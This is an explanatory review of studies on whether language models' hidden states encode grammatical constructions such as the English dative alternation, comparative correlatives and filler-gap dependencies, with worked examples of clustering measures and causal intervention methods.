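*Investigating representations of verb bias in neural language models* (Hawkins, Yamakoshi and colleagues, 2020) measured people's preferences between the double-object form ("gave the man the book") and the prepositional form ("gave the book to the man"). Its data set, DAIS (Dative Alternation and Information Structure), contains 5,000 pairs of sentences, which combine 200 verbs with five kinds of recipient ("him", "the man", "a man", "the man from work" and "a man from work") and five transferred objects per verb. Half of the verbs can take both forms according to a standard classification, and the other half can take only the prepositional form. About ten people judged each pair by moving a slider towards the version they preferred.

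Verbs that supposedly allow only the prepositional form overlapped considerably with verbs that also allow the double object, and the 200 verbs formed a continuum. Their order was stable, with a correlation of 0.95 between random halves of the data. People preferred the double object more when the recipient was short or definite, and the estimated effect of length was about four times that of definiteness. These effects could outweigh that of the verb, as people rated the double object higher when a supposedly prepositional-only verb had a pronoun recipient than when a verb that allows both forms had a long, indefinite one.

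Graded ratings don't show that the categories themselves are graded. In a 1983 experiment by Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman, people rated 3 as a better odd number than 447, although both are equally odd. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that graded ratings are also compatible with a categorical grammar, because the gradation could come from several yes-or-no factors acting together or from differences between people.

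### Five tiers of preference in Pythia

Rakshit and Goldberg tested whether hidden states reflect these preferences. They divided the DAIS sentences into five tiers by how strongly people preferred one version to the other. The top tier contains the 10% with the strongest preferences, and the bottom tier contains the 10% with the weakest.

"Maria asked him some questions" is a double-object sentence from the top tier, and "Michael took the woman the blanket" is one from the bottom tier.

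Each tier also has an equal number of prepositional sentences, and people strongly preferred the prepositional form for those in the top tier. The researchers expected the two constructions to be furthest apart in the top tier and closest together in the bottom tier, where the grammatical difference is just as clear but neither form suits the words better.

They averaged the token vectors for each sentence at all 24 layers of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. They used principal components analysis to reduce each average to 150 numbers, which kept 88% of the variation, and scaled the results to length 1. They then measured separation in two ways.

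Energy distance, like the GDV, compares distances between groups with distances within them, but it doesn't rescale the dimensions. For two groups of vectors, X and Y, its square is

E² = 2 × (average distance between X and Y) − (average distance within X) − (average distance within Y).

The averages within a group include each point's distance from itself, which is 0. Here are three examples with two points per group, all on a line.

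| X | Y | Between | Within X | Within Y | E² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 5 and 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 0 and 5 | 2 and 7 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 3 and 5 | 1 and 7 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The groups are clearly apart in the top row and overlap in the middle row. In the bottom row, both groups are centred at 4 and differ only in their spread. Energy distance is 0 only if the two distributions are identical, so it can also rise because the sentences with one construction are more varied than those with the other.

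Jensen-Shannon divergence compares how two groups are distributed over a set of regions. Rakshit and Goldberg chose 1,000 random directions, called anchors, and assigned each sentence vector to the nearest one. If pᵢ is the proportion of double-object sentences at anchor i, qᵢ is the proportion of prepositional sentences there, and mᵢ is the average of the two, the divergence is

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / mᵢ).

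The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two constructions is 0 if their proportions match at every anchor. It reaches its maximum of ln 2 (about 0.693) if no anchor has sentences of both kinds. Suppose three anchors have 80%, 20% and 0% of the double-object sentences and 0%, 20% and 80% of the prepositional ones. The averages are 40%, 20% and 40%, so the sum for each construction is 0.8 × ln 2 + 0.2 × ln 1, and the divergence, which is the mean of the two sums, is 0.55. If there are two anchors, with 60% and 40% of the double-object sentences and 40% and 60% of the prepositional ones, the divergence is 0.02.

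### The strongest preferences go with the most separation

At nearly every layer, both measures were highest for the top tier and decreased in order through the lower tiers. Energy distance dipped slightly in the middle layers and then rose sharply, while the divergence rose early and stayed high. The divergence reached about 0.6 in the top tier. If every anchor either belonged to one construction or had equal proportions of both, as in the three-anchor example, a divergence of 0.6 would mean that 87% of the sentences were at anchors exclusive to their construction. Rakshit and Goldberg found the same order of tiers in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

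The divergence of 0.6 may be too high, because there are few sentences for 1,000 anchors. Suppose a tier has 500 sentences per construction, and every sentence is equally likely to fall at any anchor. The expected divergence is then about 0.43, even though the constructions don't differ, because many anchors have sentences of only one kind by chance. Real sentence vectors bunch at fewer anchors, which should make the inflation smaller. The researchers averaged over 20 random sets of anchors, but this doesn't solve the problem because the sentences stay the same. Shuffling the construction labels within each tier would show how much of the 0.6 is due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain the order of the tiers if they are equally large.

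### How a constant difference can look graded

Differences in wording could also explain the order of the tiers. In the top tier, the double-object and prepositional sentences have different words. "Ava gave him a book" suits the double object, while "Ava said something to him" suits the prepositional form. In the bottom tier, both constructions use similar verbs and recipients. Sentence length probably differs more in the top tier too, because people prefer the double object with short recipients. "Ava gave him a book" has five words and "Ava gave a book to the man from work" has nine, whereas two versions of the same item differ by only one word.

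Suppose sentence vectors vary along a single line, and changing the construction always moves a sentence by 2. The verbs and recipients also affect its position.

| People's preference for the item | Double-object version | Prepositional version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly double object | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| None | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Strongly prepositional | −1 | −3 | 2 |

The gap is 6 in the top tier (3 versus −3) and 2 in the bottom tier (1 versus −1), so the separation looks graded even though the construction makes the same difference to every sentence. Using two measures doesn't help, because both would pick up the difference in words.

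Comparing both versions of the same strongly biased item would help, and DAIS already contains the necessary sentences. If the two versions were equally far apart in every tier, the grading would come from the choice of items. If they were further apart when people had a stronger preference, differences between items could not explain the grading. Researchers would still have to check that the extra distance didn't come from the oddness of sentences such as "Ava said him something". They could test whether the vectors differ in the same direction as they do for items without a preference.

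Comparing prepositional sentences with one another would also be useful. In the example, the ones in the top and bottom rows are at 1 and −3, a larger gap than the construction produces. Dunn and Eida's classifiers could likewise separate two halves of a single construction in the same Pythia model.

Rakshit and Goldberg count lexical fit as part of the construction, so they would not regard the effect of the words as a confound. In their view, knowing the double object includes knowing that "transfer" and "explain" rarely occur in it, while "guarantee" strongly favours it though it is similarly formal. This definition is reasonable, but the vectors for "guarantee" and "explain" also differ in ways unrelated to datives. One could put the verbs and recipients from the top tier into sentences with neither construction, such as "He gave generously" and "He said nothing". If their vectors were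 just as far apart there, the extra separation in the top tier would not be evidence about the double object.

Hawkins and colleagues trained regressions to predict people's ratings from hidden states. For the larger of two GPT-2 models, predictions at the verb, before the rest of the sentence appears, were already good in the earliest layers. An average over the whole sentence includes the verb, so it can separate the top tier partly by differences between verbs.

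In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) used the same 22 verbs in both constructions. They could use Llama models' hidden states at the verb to predict how strongly each verb favoured one form. But their regression had 50 predictors and only 22 different values to predict, so it could have succeeded by identifying the individual verbs.

Graded distances are also compatible with a sharp boundary. Only the prepositional sentences have a preposition before the recipient, so a probe could probably tell the two constructions apart almost perfectly, even in the bottom tier. The model could therefore have both an all-or-nothing distinction between the two forms and graded information about which one suits the words.

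### Whether the preferences belong to the construction

In a conference poster about the study, Rakshit and Goldberg describe the effects of verbs, length and definiteness as "construction-specific constraints", which is only partly true of length. Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, trained small models on about 88 million words. A model trained on the ordinary text learned to prefer the double object when the recipient was shorter than the thing given. Across 155 verbs, its preferences correlated at 0.50 with the ratings in DAIS, compared with 0.59 for the smaller GPT-2.

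When the researchers replaced every dative in the training text with its alternative version, the usual preferences disappeared, so models learn from datives themselves. But when the researchers removed all datives, the preference for putting the shorter phrase first remained. It faded as they rearranged the remaining sentences to put longer phrases first.

The models evidently learned part of the length preference from English word order in general. A model could therefore represent constructions as sharp categories and still treat some double objects as more typical than others, because it also has a general preference for putting short phrases first. Verb preferences more likely reflect knowledge of the construction itself, since a general preference about length can't explain why "guarantee" and "explain" differ.

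### How a construction shifts the meaning of a word

Keeping the words the same avoids much of the difficulty with the top tier. *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions* (Chronis, Mahowald and Erk, 2023) did this by comparing expressions such as "a beautiful three days" with "three beautiful days". Linguists have argued that the unusual order presents the days as a single unit, rather like a measurement.

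The method relies on feature norms, which record the properties that people associate with words. Chronis and colleagues trained a model to predict these properties from a word's BERT vectors from many uses of the word. They then ran the model on the word's vector from a single sentence to estimate how strongly each property applied in that sentence.

In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the features that rose most in the "a beautiful three days" pattern were "measure", "one", "green", "unit" and "grow". For "meals", the value for "measure" was 0.18 in "They consumed an ugly five meals" and 0.05 in "They consumed five ugly meals". "Measure", "one" and "unit" fit the linguists' description, but "green" and "grow" have no obvious connection with it, and "one" might only reflect the word "a". Chronis and colleagues caution that they can't be certain which effects come from BERT and which come from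 the model that predicts the features.

They also swapped the subjects and objects of 486 sentences, which gave sentences like "a head stuck her chambermaid around the corner". The same word had higher values for features associated with living things when it was the subject than when it was the object. A classifier that used the predicted features to tell subjects from objects was right 80% of the time for the original sentences and 73% for the swapped ones. The word's new role had a clear effect, but its usual role still mattered.

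*semantic-features* (Ranganathan, Jha and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to the dative alternation. In "I sent London the letter", London sounds like a person or an organisation that can receive something, whereas in "I sent the letter to London" it can be just a place. The features predicted from layer 8 of BERT, on a scale from 0 to 6, showed the same contrast.

| Feature of "London" | Double object | Prepositional |
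|---|---|---|
| Moves like a living thing | 1.19 | 0.43 |
| Has a human-like body | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Has human-like intentions | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Has a human-like face | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| Talks | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| Has a fixed location | 1.83 | 3.43 |
| Brings a setting to mind | 2.59 | 4.43 |

They repeated the comparison with 450 pairs of sentences, combining 15 names that could belong to a person or a place, such as "Jordan", with six verbs and five senders. In BERT, RoBERTa and a related model called ALBERT, names were more person-like in the double object version and more place-like in the prepositional one at almost every layer. The differences were largest in layers 6 to 9.

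The shift is a matter of degree. Even in the double object, "London" scores higher on both place features than on any person feature. The verb, name and object are the same in both versions, so word choice can't explain the difference, though it might in Rakshit and Goldberg's top tier.

The word "to" could still explain the difference. Place names often follow "to" in ordinary text, as in "We drove to London", so BERT might make the name more place-like after "to" without linking the double object to receiving. Sentences such as "I sketched London" would be a useful comparison, because the name comes straight after the verb but London doesn't receive anything. If the name were less person-like there than in "I sent London the letter", its position after the verb could not be the whole explanation.

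### Words that a construction attracts

Corpus linguists measure how well a word suits a construction by comparing how often the two occur together with how often each occurs elsewhere. Veenboer and Bloem (2023), in *Using Collostructional Analysis to evaluate BERT's representation of linguistic constructions*, compared such counts with BERT's predictions for the pattern "an accident waiting to happen". They found 35 examples in the British National Corpus, 14 with "accident" and 12 with "disaster". When they hid the noun and averaged BERT's predictions over all the examples, the most likely words were "event", "disaster", "accident" and "explosion".

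The overlap between the two ranked lists was 0.455, where 1 means identical. This score depends on how heavily the top of each list is weighted, and the researchers report it for the weighting that made it highest. Most nouns in the corpus list occurred only once in the pattern, so its lower ranks are largely a matter of chance. The agreement on "accident" and "disaster" is more informative than the overall score.

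For the double object, they used SBERT, a version of BERT adapted for comparing whole sentences. They averaged the vectors of nine simple examples, such as "You showed me some cards", and searched about six million sentences in the corpus for the closest matches. Of the 20 nearest sentences, 14 were double objects, 3 were prepositional datives and 3 were neither, including "I said take the bus". An earlier search had found about 14,000 double objects in the corpus, or roughly 0.2% of its sentences, so 14 out of 20 is far more than chance would produce. Seven of the 14 had verbs that didn't occur in the nine examples.

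Veenboer and Bloem found no evidence that SBERT separates the double object from the prepositional form, which has a similar meaning. Of the 17 datives their search returned, 82% were double objects, almost the same as the share among all datives in the corpus (81.5%). With only 17 sentences, the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 96%. SBERT also has additional training that encourages similar vectors for sentences with similar meanings, which could weaken a distinction between the forms that is present in ordinary BERT.

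The nearest sentences were not simply the most typical double objects. The verbs most strongly attracted to the construction in the corpus counts were "give", "tell" and "hand", but of the 14 double objects the search returned, three had "give" and none had "tell" or "hand". Four had "send", which ranks seventh for attraction. However, the nine starting examples strongly influence which sentences come out nearest. A fairer test would start from a large sample of double objects and check whether a verb's attraction to the construction predicts how close its sentences are to the centre.

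## Whether models use what the clusters show

A language model can compute information that it never uses. Each layer reads the hidden states through its own learned weights, and a difference between two hidden states has no effect if no later layer's weights respond to it. A probe can still detect such a difference because it has its own weights, and a clustering algorithm counts it like any other difference. Clustering and probing therefore show only that a model's hidden states differ between syntactic constructions.

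Other evidence is needed to show that the difference between hidden states affects the model's predictions, and that those predictions are right about what the construction means. A model that fills the gap in "The more you practise, ___ better you get" with "the" has used the form of the pattern, but it might still fail to predict which of two people will play better if one practises more.

### Recognising a comparative correlative

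"The better your syntax, the better your semantics" is a comparative correlative. Each half begins with "the" and a comparative, and the sentence means that the two qualities rise together. In *Explaining pretrained language models' understanding of linguistic structures using construction grammar*, Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2023) tested models separately on the construction's form and its meaning, extending a 2022 study.

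To test the form, the researchers wanted pairs of sentences with the same words, only one of which was a comparative correlative. "The harder the two cats fight" can begin a comparative correlative, but "The harder two fight the cats" normally can't, because "the harder two" reads as the subject. They used a small set of rules to generate sentences of both kinds and inserted extra phrases to lengthen some of them. They then trained linear probes on averaged token vectors from short sentences and tested them on sentences of all lengths with new adverbs, numbers, nouns and verbs.

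From the third layer on, the probes could separate the two kinds of sentence in the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Scores were nearly perfect for DeBERTa, a newer model of the same type. Vocabulary can't explain this, but neighbouring words can, because the comparative in the generated sentences comes directly before "the" in every correct version and directly before a number in every incorrect one.

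A second, more varied set came from web text. It had 9,710 comparative correlatives and 533 sentences that only resembled them, such as "Subtract the smaller from the larger". The test sentences had sequences of word classes that did not occur in training. Accuracy was at least 80% from the middle layers on, though it was already above chance in the first layers, where the probes could use differences in vocabulary.

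### Applying its meaning

To test the meaning, Weissweiler and colleagues gave the models rules to apply. One text began with two comparative correlatives, which stated that stronger people are faster and weaker people are slower. It then described Terry as stronger than John and ended with "Therefore, Terry will be ___ than John." The researchers checked whether "faster" was more probable than "slower" in the gap. They generated 144,800 sentences from 20 adjectives, their opposites and 33 names.

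They also changed the order of the two rules, because models often repeat the most recent candidate. In another version, they swapped the adjectives, so that stronger people were slower and the right answer became "slower".

| Model | Accuracy, right answer in the first rule | Accuracy, right answer in the second rule | Results that changed when the adjectives were exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base | 38% | 65% | 76% |
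| BERT, large | 37% | 67% | 73% |
| RoBERTa, base | 62% | 53% | 76% |
| RoBERTa, large | 56% | 68% | 79% |
| DeBERTa, four sizes | 47–51% | 49–51% | 82–100% |

BERT mostly chose whichever adjective came last. The final column counts answers that switched between right and wrong. A model that applied the rule would be right both times, whereas one that always chose "faster" would switch every time. All of these models were much closer to switching every time.

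Weissweiler and colleagues then corrected for such preferences by dividing each adjective's probability by its probability in sentences without the relevant information. They conclude that no model did clearly better than chance, but the larger RoBERTa scored 70% and 78% after one version of this correction. Two of their tables also differ on the uncorrected scores for one size of DeBERTa, which are 48% and 49% in the first table and 67% and 76% in the second. The second table can't be entirely right, because if accuracy is 67% both before and after the adjectives are exchanged, at most 65% of the results can change, and the table gives 82%.

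OPT, a family of left-to-right models, at first seemed to do better, but its models were repeating the order of the names in the preceding sentence. The researchers compared the probability of "Terry will be faster than John" with that of "John will be faster than Terry", and larger versions usually favoured the right one. In this test, the right answer always named the two people in the same order as the sentence before it. When the researchers instead wrote "Terry is less strong than John", so that the right answer reversed the order, the scores roughly inverted.

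These failures don't show that the comparative correlative caused them. The task also requires applying a general rule to two named people, so the models might have failed just as badly with "If you are stronger, you are faster". Testing a version with "if" would have separated the two difficulties.

### Newer models and look-alike constructions

Later tests check whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Beyond Memorization* used this task for eight constructions and for sentences that look like them but mean something else. "She hammered the metal flat" is a resultative, which means the hammering made the metal flat. "A famous emperor buried scholars alive" has the same word classes in the same order, but burying the scholars did not make them alive.

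In *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning*, Mackintosh, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025) asked whether extra training would help with the look-alikes. They generated examples of the eight constructions from templates and trained two small models on them, keeping the test verbs out of the training examples. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

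| | Ordinary examples | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 58% |
| o1 | 90% | 46% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 74% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, before training | 57% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, after training | 66% | 39% |
| Mistral, 8 billion, before training | 49% | 36% |
| Mistral, 8 billion, after training | 63% | 37% |

The first four rows are from the earlier study. Mackintosh and colleagues ran GPT-4o themselves and measured 64% on the look-alikes. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised this by only one percentage point.

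They conclude that the models rely on surface cues. Their training data could also explain the small gains. The examples came from the eight constructions and not from the look-alikes, so a model could learn that an adjective after the object always describes a result, which is the mistake the second test is designed to catch. In a check of 100 examples, many of the correct conclusions nearly repeated the original sentence. Training on these could improve a model's grasp of the task without teaching it much about constructions.

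The best models of 2024 were therefore about as good as people on ordinary examples but much worse on look-alikes. The comparative correlative study had not found that BERT and its relatives matched people on ordinary examples. The newest model in this research is GPT-5, but Oba and Sugawara tested it on other questions, so these scores are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show what produced the answers. A model could use the words "hammered", "metal" and "flat" alone to conclude that the metal became flat. Finding the cause requires changing something and seeing whether the output changes.

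### Hiding words

The simplest intervention is to change the input. To study "so ... that", Rozner and colleagues hid "so" and recorded the probability the model gave it, which they call global affinity. It shows how strongly the whole context predicts the word, but not which part of the context is responsible.

For that they use local affinity, which takes three steps:

1. Hide one word and record the probabilities of all possible words in the gap.
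2. Hide a second word as well and record the probabilities for the first gap again.
3. Calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities.

In "day after day", for instance, the first "day" makes the second easy to predict. Hiding both should change the prediction a lot, which gives a high local affinity.

Rozner and colleagues applied this to 31 sentences such as "I was so excited that I saw you that I told my Mom". Here "so" belongs with the second "that", because the excitement caused the telling. In all 31 sentences, including one with five "that" clauses, RoBERTa's prediction of "so" depended most on the "that" introducing the consequence. The correct "that" comes last in the examples they print. If it comes earlier in some of the others, position alone is unlikely to explain the result.

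They also tested whether RoBERTa had learned which kinds of word fit a slot. They hid 99 comparatives in comparative correlatives and, for each one, took RoBERTa's most likely replacements, enough to cover 98% of the probability. For 95 of the 99, every replacement was a comparative.

*BabyLM's First Constructions* repeated the tests on models trained on 10 million or 100 million words, amounts closer to what a child hears. The table gives the average probability of the hidden word for the larger RoBERTa and for the best small model of each size.

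| Hidden word | RoBERTa | 100 million words | 10 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "let" in "let alone" | 99% | 95% | 45% |
| "much" in "much less" | 94% | 62% | 6% |
| "with" in "filled the hall with applause" | 95% | 92% | 84% |
| "way" in the *way* construction | 85% | 63% | 32% |
| "at" in "kicked at the ball" | 43% | 19% | 11% |
| Noun in phrases like "day upon day" | 94% | 81% | 18% |

The nouns in the last row came from phrases that never occurred in the training text of the 100-million-word model. A general tendency to repeat words could account for some of that score. But RoBERTa repeated nouns less readily around "by" and "to" than around "upon" and "after", and English speakers also use the "by" and "to" patterns less freely.

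"Let alone" and "much less" mean nearly the same, yet the small models learned "let alone" better. Rozner and colleagues found "much less" more often in the training text (765 times, against 439 for "let alone"), but only about 13% of those were uses of the construction, and the rest were phrases such as "worked much less than Mary". They also report that models with higher scores on constructions did better on general language tests, with an average correlation of 0.78. A better-trained model will tend to do better at both, so this doesn't show that knowing constructions helped.

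Words can have high affinity without forming a construction. When "hardware" is hidden in "Alice went to the hardware store and bought a hammer", RoBERTa gives it a probability of 0.92 because hardware stores sell hammers. A construction can also be present when affinity is low. "Band" helps RoBERTa predict the name in "My favorite band is Green Day", but if the sentence also mentions a concert, hiding "band" makes almost no difference because "concert" is enough to predict the name.

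Masking the words of a construction shows that they influence what the model predicts elsewhere in the sentence. It doesn't show which part of the hidden states carries that influence, so the clusters could play no role in it.

### Exchanging hidden states between sentences

A more direct test changes a hidden state while the model is processing a sentence. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) applied this test to sentences in which a phrase appears away from its usual place. In "I know who the man liked", "who" is understood as the object of "liked", so the sentence can end there. "I know that the man liked" needs an object such as "him". Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap.

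Boguraev and colleagues ran the model on both sentences and copied one component of the hidden state from the first into the second. If **s** is the vector from the sentence with the gap, **b** is the vector at the same position in the other sentence and **a** is a direction of length 1, the new vector is

**b** + (**s** · **a** − **b** · **a**) **a**.

For example, if **b** = (1, 2), **s** = (5, 7) and **a** = (1, 0), the new vector is (5, 2), with the first coordinate from **s** and the second from **b**. The researchers trained **a**, without changing the model, so that after the exchange the model would predict a full stop instead of "him".

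Their measure of success adds the natural logarithms of two probability ratios, that of "him" to the full stop before the exchange and that of the full stop to "him" after it. If "him" starts out ten times as likely as the full stop and ends up a tenth as likely, the score is ln 10 + ln 10, or about 4.6. An exchange with no effect scores 0.

Because **a** is trained for its effect on the output, it may be a direction that works only for the training sentences. Boguraev and colleagues therefore trained it on six constructions and tested it on a seventh. The seven included questions, relative clauses ("the boy who the man liked") and clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked"). One control was subject-verb agreement. The other was a choice between verbs like "ran", which can end a sentence, and verbs like "liked", which usually can't. The second control has the same two outputs, a full stop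 and "him", so it would reveal whether the direction simply made full stops more likely.

In Pythia, the direction had a significantly larger effect on the seventh construction than on either control at every position tested in sentences with one clause. So Pythia partly relies on the same internal component for constructions such as questions and clefts, even though their words and uses differ. A cluster analysis could place them in separate groups and miss this.

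The component wasn't fully general. Exchanges worked better when both sentences involved people or both involved things. Directions from common constructions tended to work in rarer ones, although those from relative clauses, the most common of the seven, did not transfer widely. Directions from one-clause sentences had little effect around the first verb of two-clause sentences such as "I know who the man said that the boy liked", but worked again at the last verb.

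*Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026) repeated the experiment at intervals while training a small model on 100 million words. It compared questions with topicalization, which is rare in English, as in "The author, the teacher liked". At the end of training, a direction from questions scored 10.6 on questions and 6.2 on topicalization. A direction from topicalization scored 9.8 on topicalization and 7.8 on questions. The effects were weak after about 10 million words, at around 3, and first became strong at 50 million. Children show some grasp of these dependencies at about 18 months, long before they have heard that many words.

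### Steering the choice between two datives

The closest existing test for the ditransitive uses priming, the tendency to repeat a sentence pattern that has just occurred. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026) found that language models produce more double-object sentences after a double-object sentence, and more prepositional sentences after a prepositional one. The effect was stronger when the sentences made sense.

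Zhou and colleagues looked for a hidden state that carries this effect. They gave Llama models a series of sentences with the same verb and construction and recorded the hidden state at the verb of the last one. They averaged ten of these vectors and added the result to the hidden state at the verb of a new sentence with no preceding text. Then they compared the probabilities of the prepositional and double-object versions.

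In the 40-layer Llama 2, vectors from layer 10 often moved the preference for the prepositional form in the same direction, whichever construction they came from. From layer 15 on, vectors from prepositional sentences raised that preference with all 22 verbs, and vectors from double-object sentences lowered it.

The researchers also edited the part of the vectors that reflected each verb's usual preference. Reversing that preference reversed its relation to the size of the priming effect, and giving every verb the same preference removed the differences between verbs. These results are better evidence that the models use verb preferences than the fact that the researchers could predict those preferences from hidden states.

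Another result shows that information can be present without being used. People and models usually show more priming after a surprising combination, such as a prepositional sentence with a verb that prefers the double object. Zhou and colleagues found that their vectors encoded this surprise, and editing that information changed the model's predictions. But the unedited vectors did not produce more priming after surprising combinations.

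Che and Li (2026) explain in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* why an edit can change a model's output without revealing how the model normally works. Researchers often push a hidden state far beyond its usual values, where it may trigger processes that ordinary text does not. In one version of Gemma 2, for example, a published feature that distinguishes unfamiliar names from familiar ones made the model decline to answer when pushed that far, but had little effect at ordinary values.

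The same caution applies to an experiment in *Steering Prepositional Phrases in Language Models* (Arnold and Gröbner, 2025). Gemma 2 completed sentences such as "The carpenter cuts the beam with a", after text that mentioned both the carpenter's saw and a notch in the beam. It named the instrument (here, the saw) in 75% of cases and the attribute (the notch) in 4%. When Arnold and Gröbner multiplied the output of one attention head by a negative number, the shares became 33% and 36%. This change reverses the head's contribution instead of removing it, and nearly a third of the completions then named neither the instrument nor the attribute.

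Che and Li propose testing whether a model uses a feature by setting the feature only to values that occur in matched sentences. Installation copies the value from a sentence that shows some behaviour into one that doesn't, and removal does the opposite. Each test's score is its effect as a share of the natural difference between the two sentences. A set of 147 features for subject-verb agreement in a small Pythia model did well on such tests, so these values can be enough to change a model's behaviour when it does use a feature.

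### A test for the ditransitive

No one appears to have published such a test of the meaning of the ditransitive. One could use the contrast between "Sam baked Pat a cake" and "Sam baked a cake for Pat", since only the second allows the cake to be for someone else. The test might work as follows:

1. Begin with a context that allows both readings, such as "Pat had promised Kim a cake but fell ill". Add one of the two sentences about Sam, then "The cake was meant for", and record the probability of "Pat".
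2. Do the same with many verbs and names, and check that "Pat" is more likely after the double object. If it isn't, there is no effect to explain.
3. For half of the verbs, find the direction that separates the two constructions' average hidden states at the full stop after the sentence about Sam.
4. For the other verbs, copy the value along that direction from the double-object sentence into its partner, then from the partner into the double-object sentence. Record the probability of "Pat" each time.

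Suppose that "Pat" has a probability of 0.9 after the double object and 0.5 after the other version, so the natural difference is 0.4. If installing the double-object value raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.6, it reproduces 25% of the difference. If removing that value lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.86, it eliminates 10% of the difference. The direction that separates the clusters would then contribute to the prediction, but most of the difference would come from something else.

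A low score for removal would need careful interpretation, because when the model reaches "meant for", it can still draw on the hidden states of "baked", "Pat" and "cake", which the edit left alone. Che and Li suggest another test for such cases, called rescue. The test disrupts an earlier layer so that the prediction changes, then restores only the value of interest in a later layer and measures how much of the original prediction returns.

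The experiment would also need comparison directions, such as a random direction or one that separates past from present tense, which should have little effect. Sentences such as "Sam called Pat a genius" would help separate meaning from form, because they have two noun phrases after the verb but describe no transfer. If values from these sentences raised the probability of "Pat" just as much, the direction would probably reflect the order of the phrases rather than the intended transfer.

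Measuring the output itself would be best. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) changed the tense and aspect of generated text by adding one direction and subtracting another, then judged the results by applying probes to the model's hidden states for that text. If the probes responded to a confound during training, they could do so again. Counting double-object sentences or measuring the probability of "Pat" avoids this problem.

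### Weak separation with a strong effect

Conversely, a construction can barely separate in the hidden states but strongly affect the output. Suppose that two sentences are 30 units apart because of their words and topics, and that the construction adds a difference of 0.5 in one further dimension. The distance becomes √(900 + 0.25), or about 30.004, which is too small a change for any cluster analysis to detect. If a later layer multiplies that dimension by 10 when computing the log-odds of the next word, the construction shifts the log-odds by 5, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 99.3%.

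Averaging over tokens can also hide a construction. Boguraev and colleagues changed predictions by editing one direction at a single position. In a ten-token sentence, a difference at one position shrinks to a tenth in the sentence average.

The "so ... that" sentences may be a real example. RoBERTa's probability for "so" separated causal excess from the other two constructions much more accurately than the probes did. But the probes used vectors from Llama 2 and ada-002, so the gap may partly reflect differences between models. Probing RoBERTa's hidden states for the same sentences would show whether it does.

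BERT has been tested with both kinds of measurement on the *way* construction. Sentences with this construction formed the tightest cluster in Liu and Wu's study, where the word "way" was visible in every one. When *BabyLM's First Constructions* hid the word, BERT-base gave it an average probability of 66%, compared with 90% for "with" in sentences like "filled the hall with applause". Other nouns often fit after "He fought his", so the tight cluster doesn't mean that the rest of the sentence strongly predicts "way".
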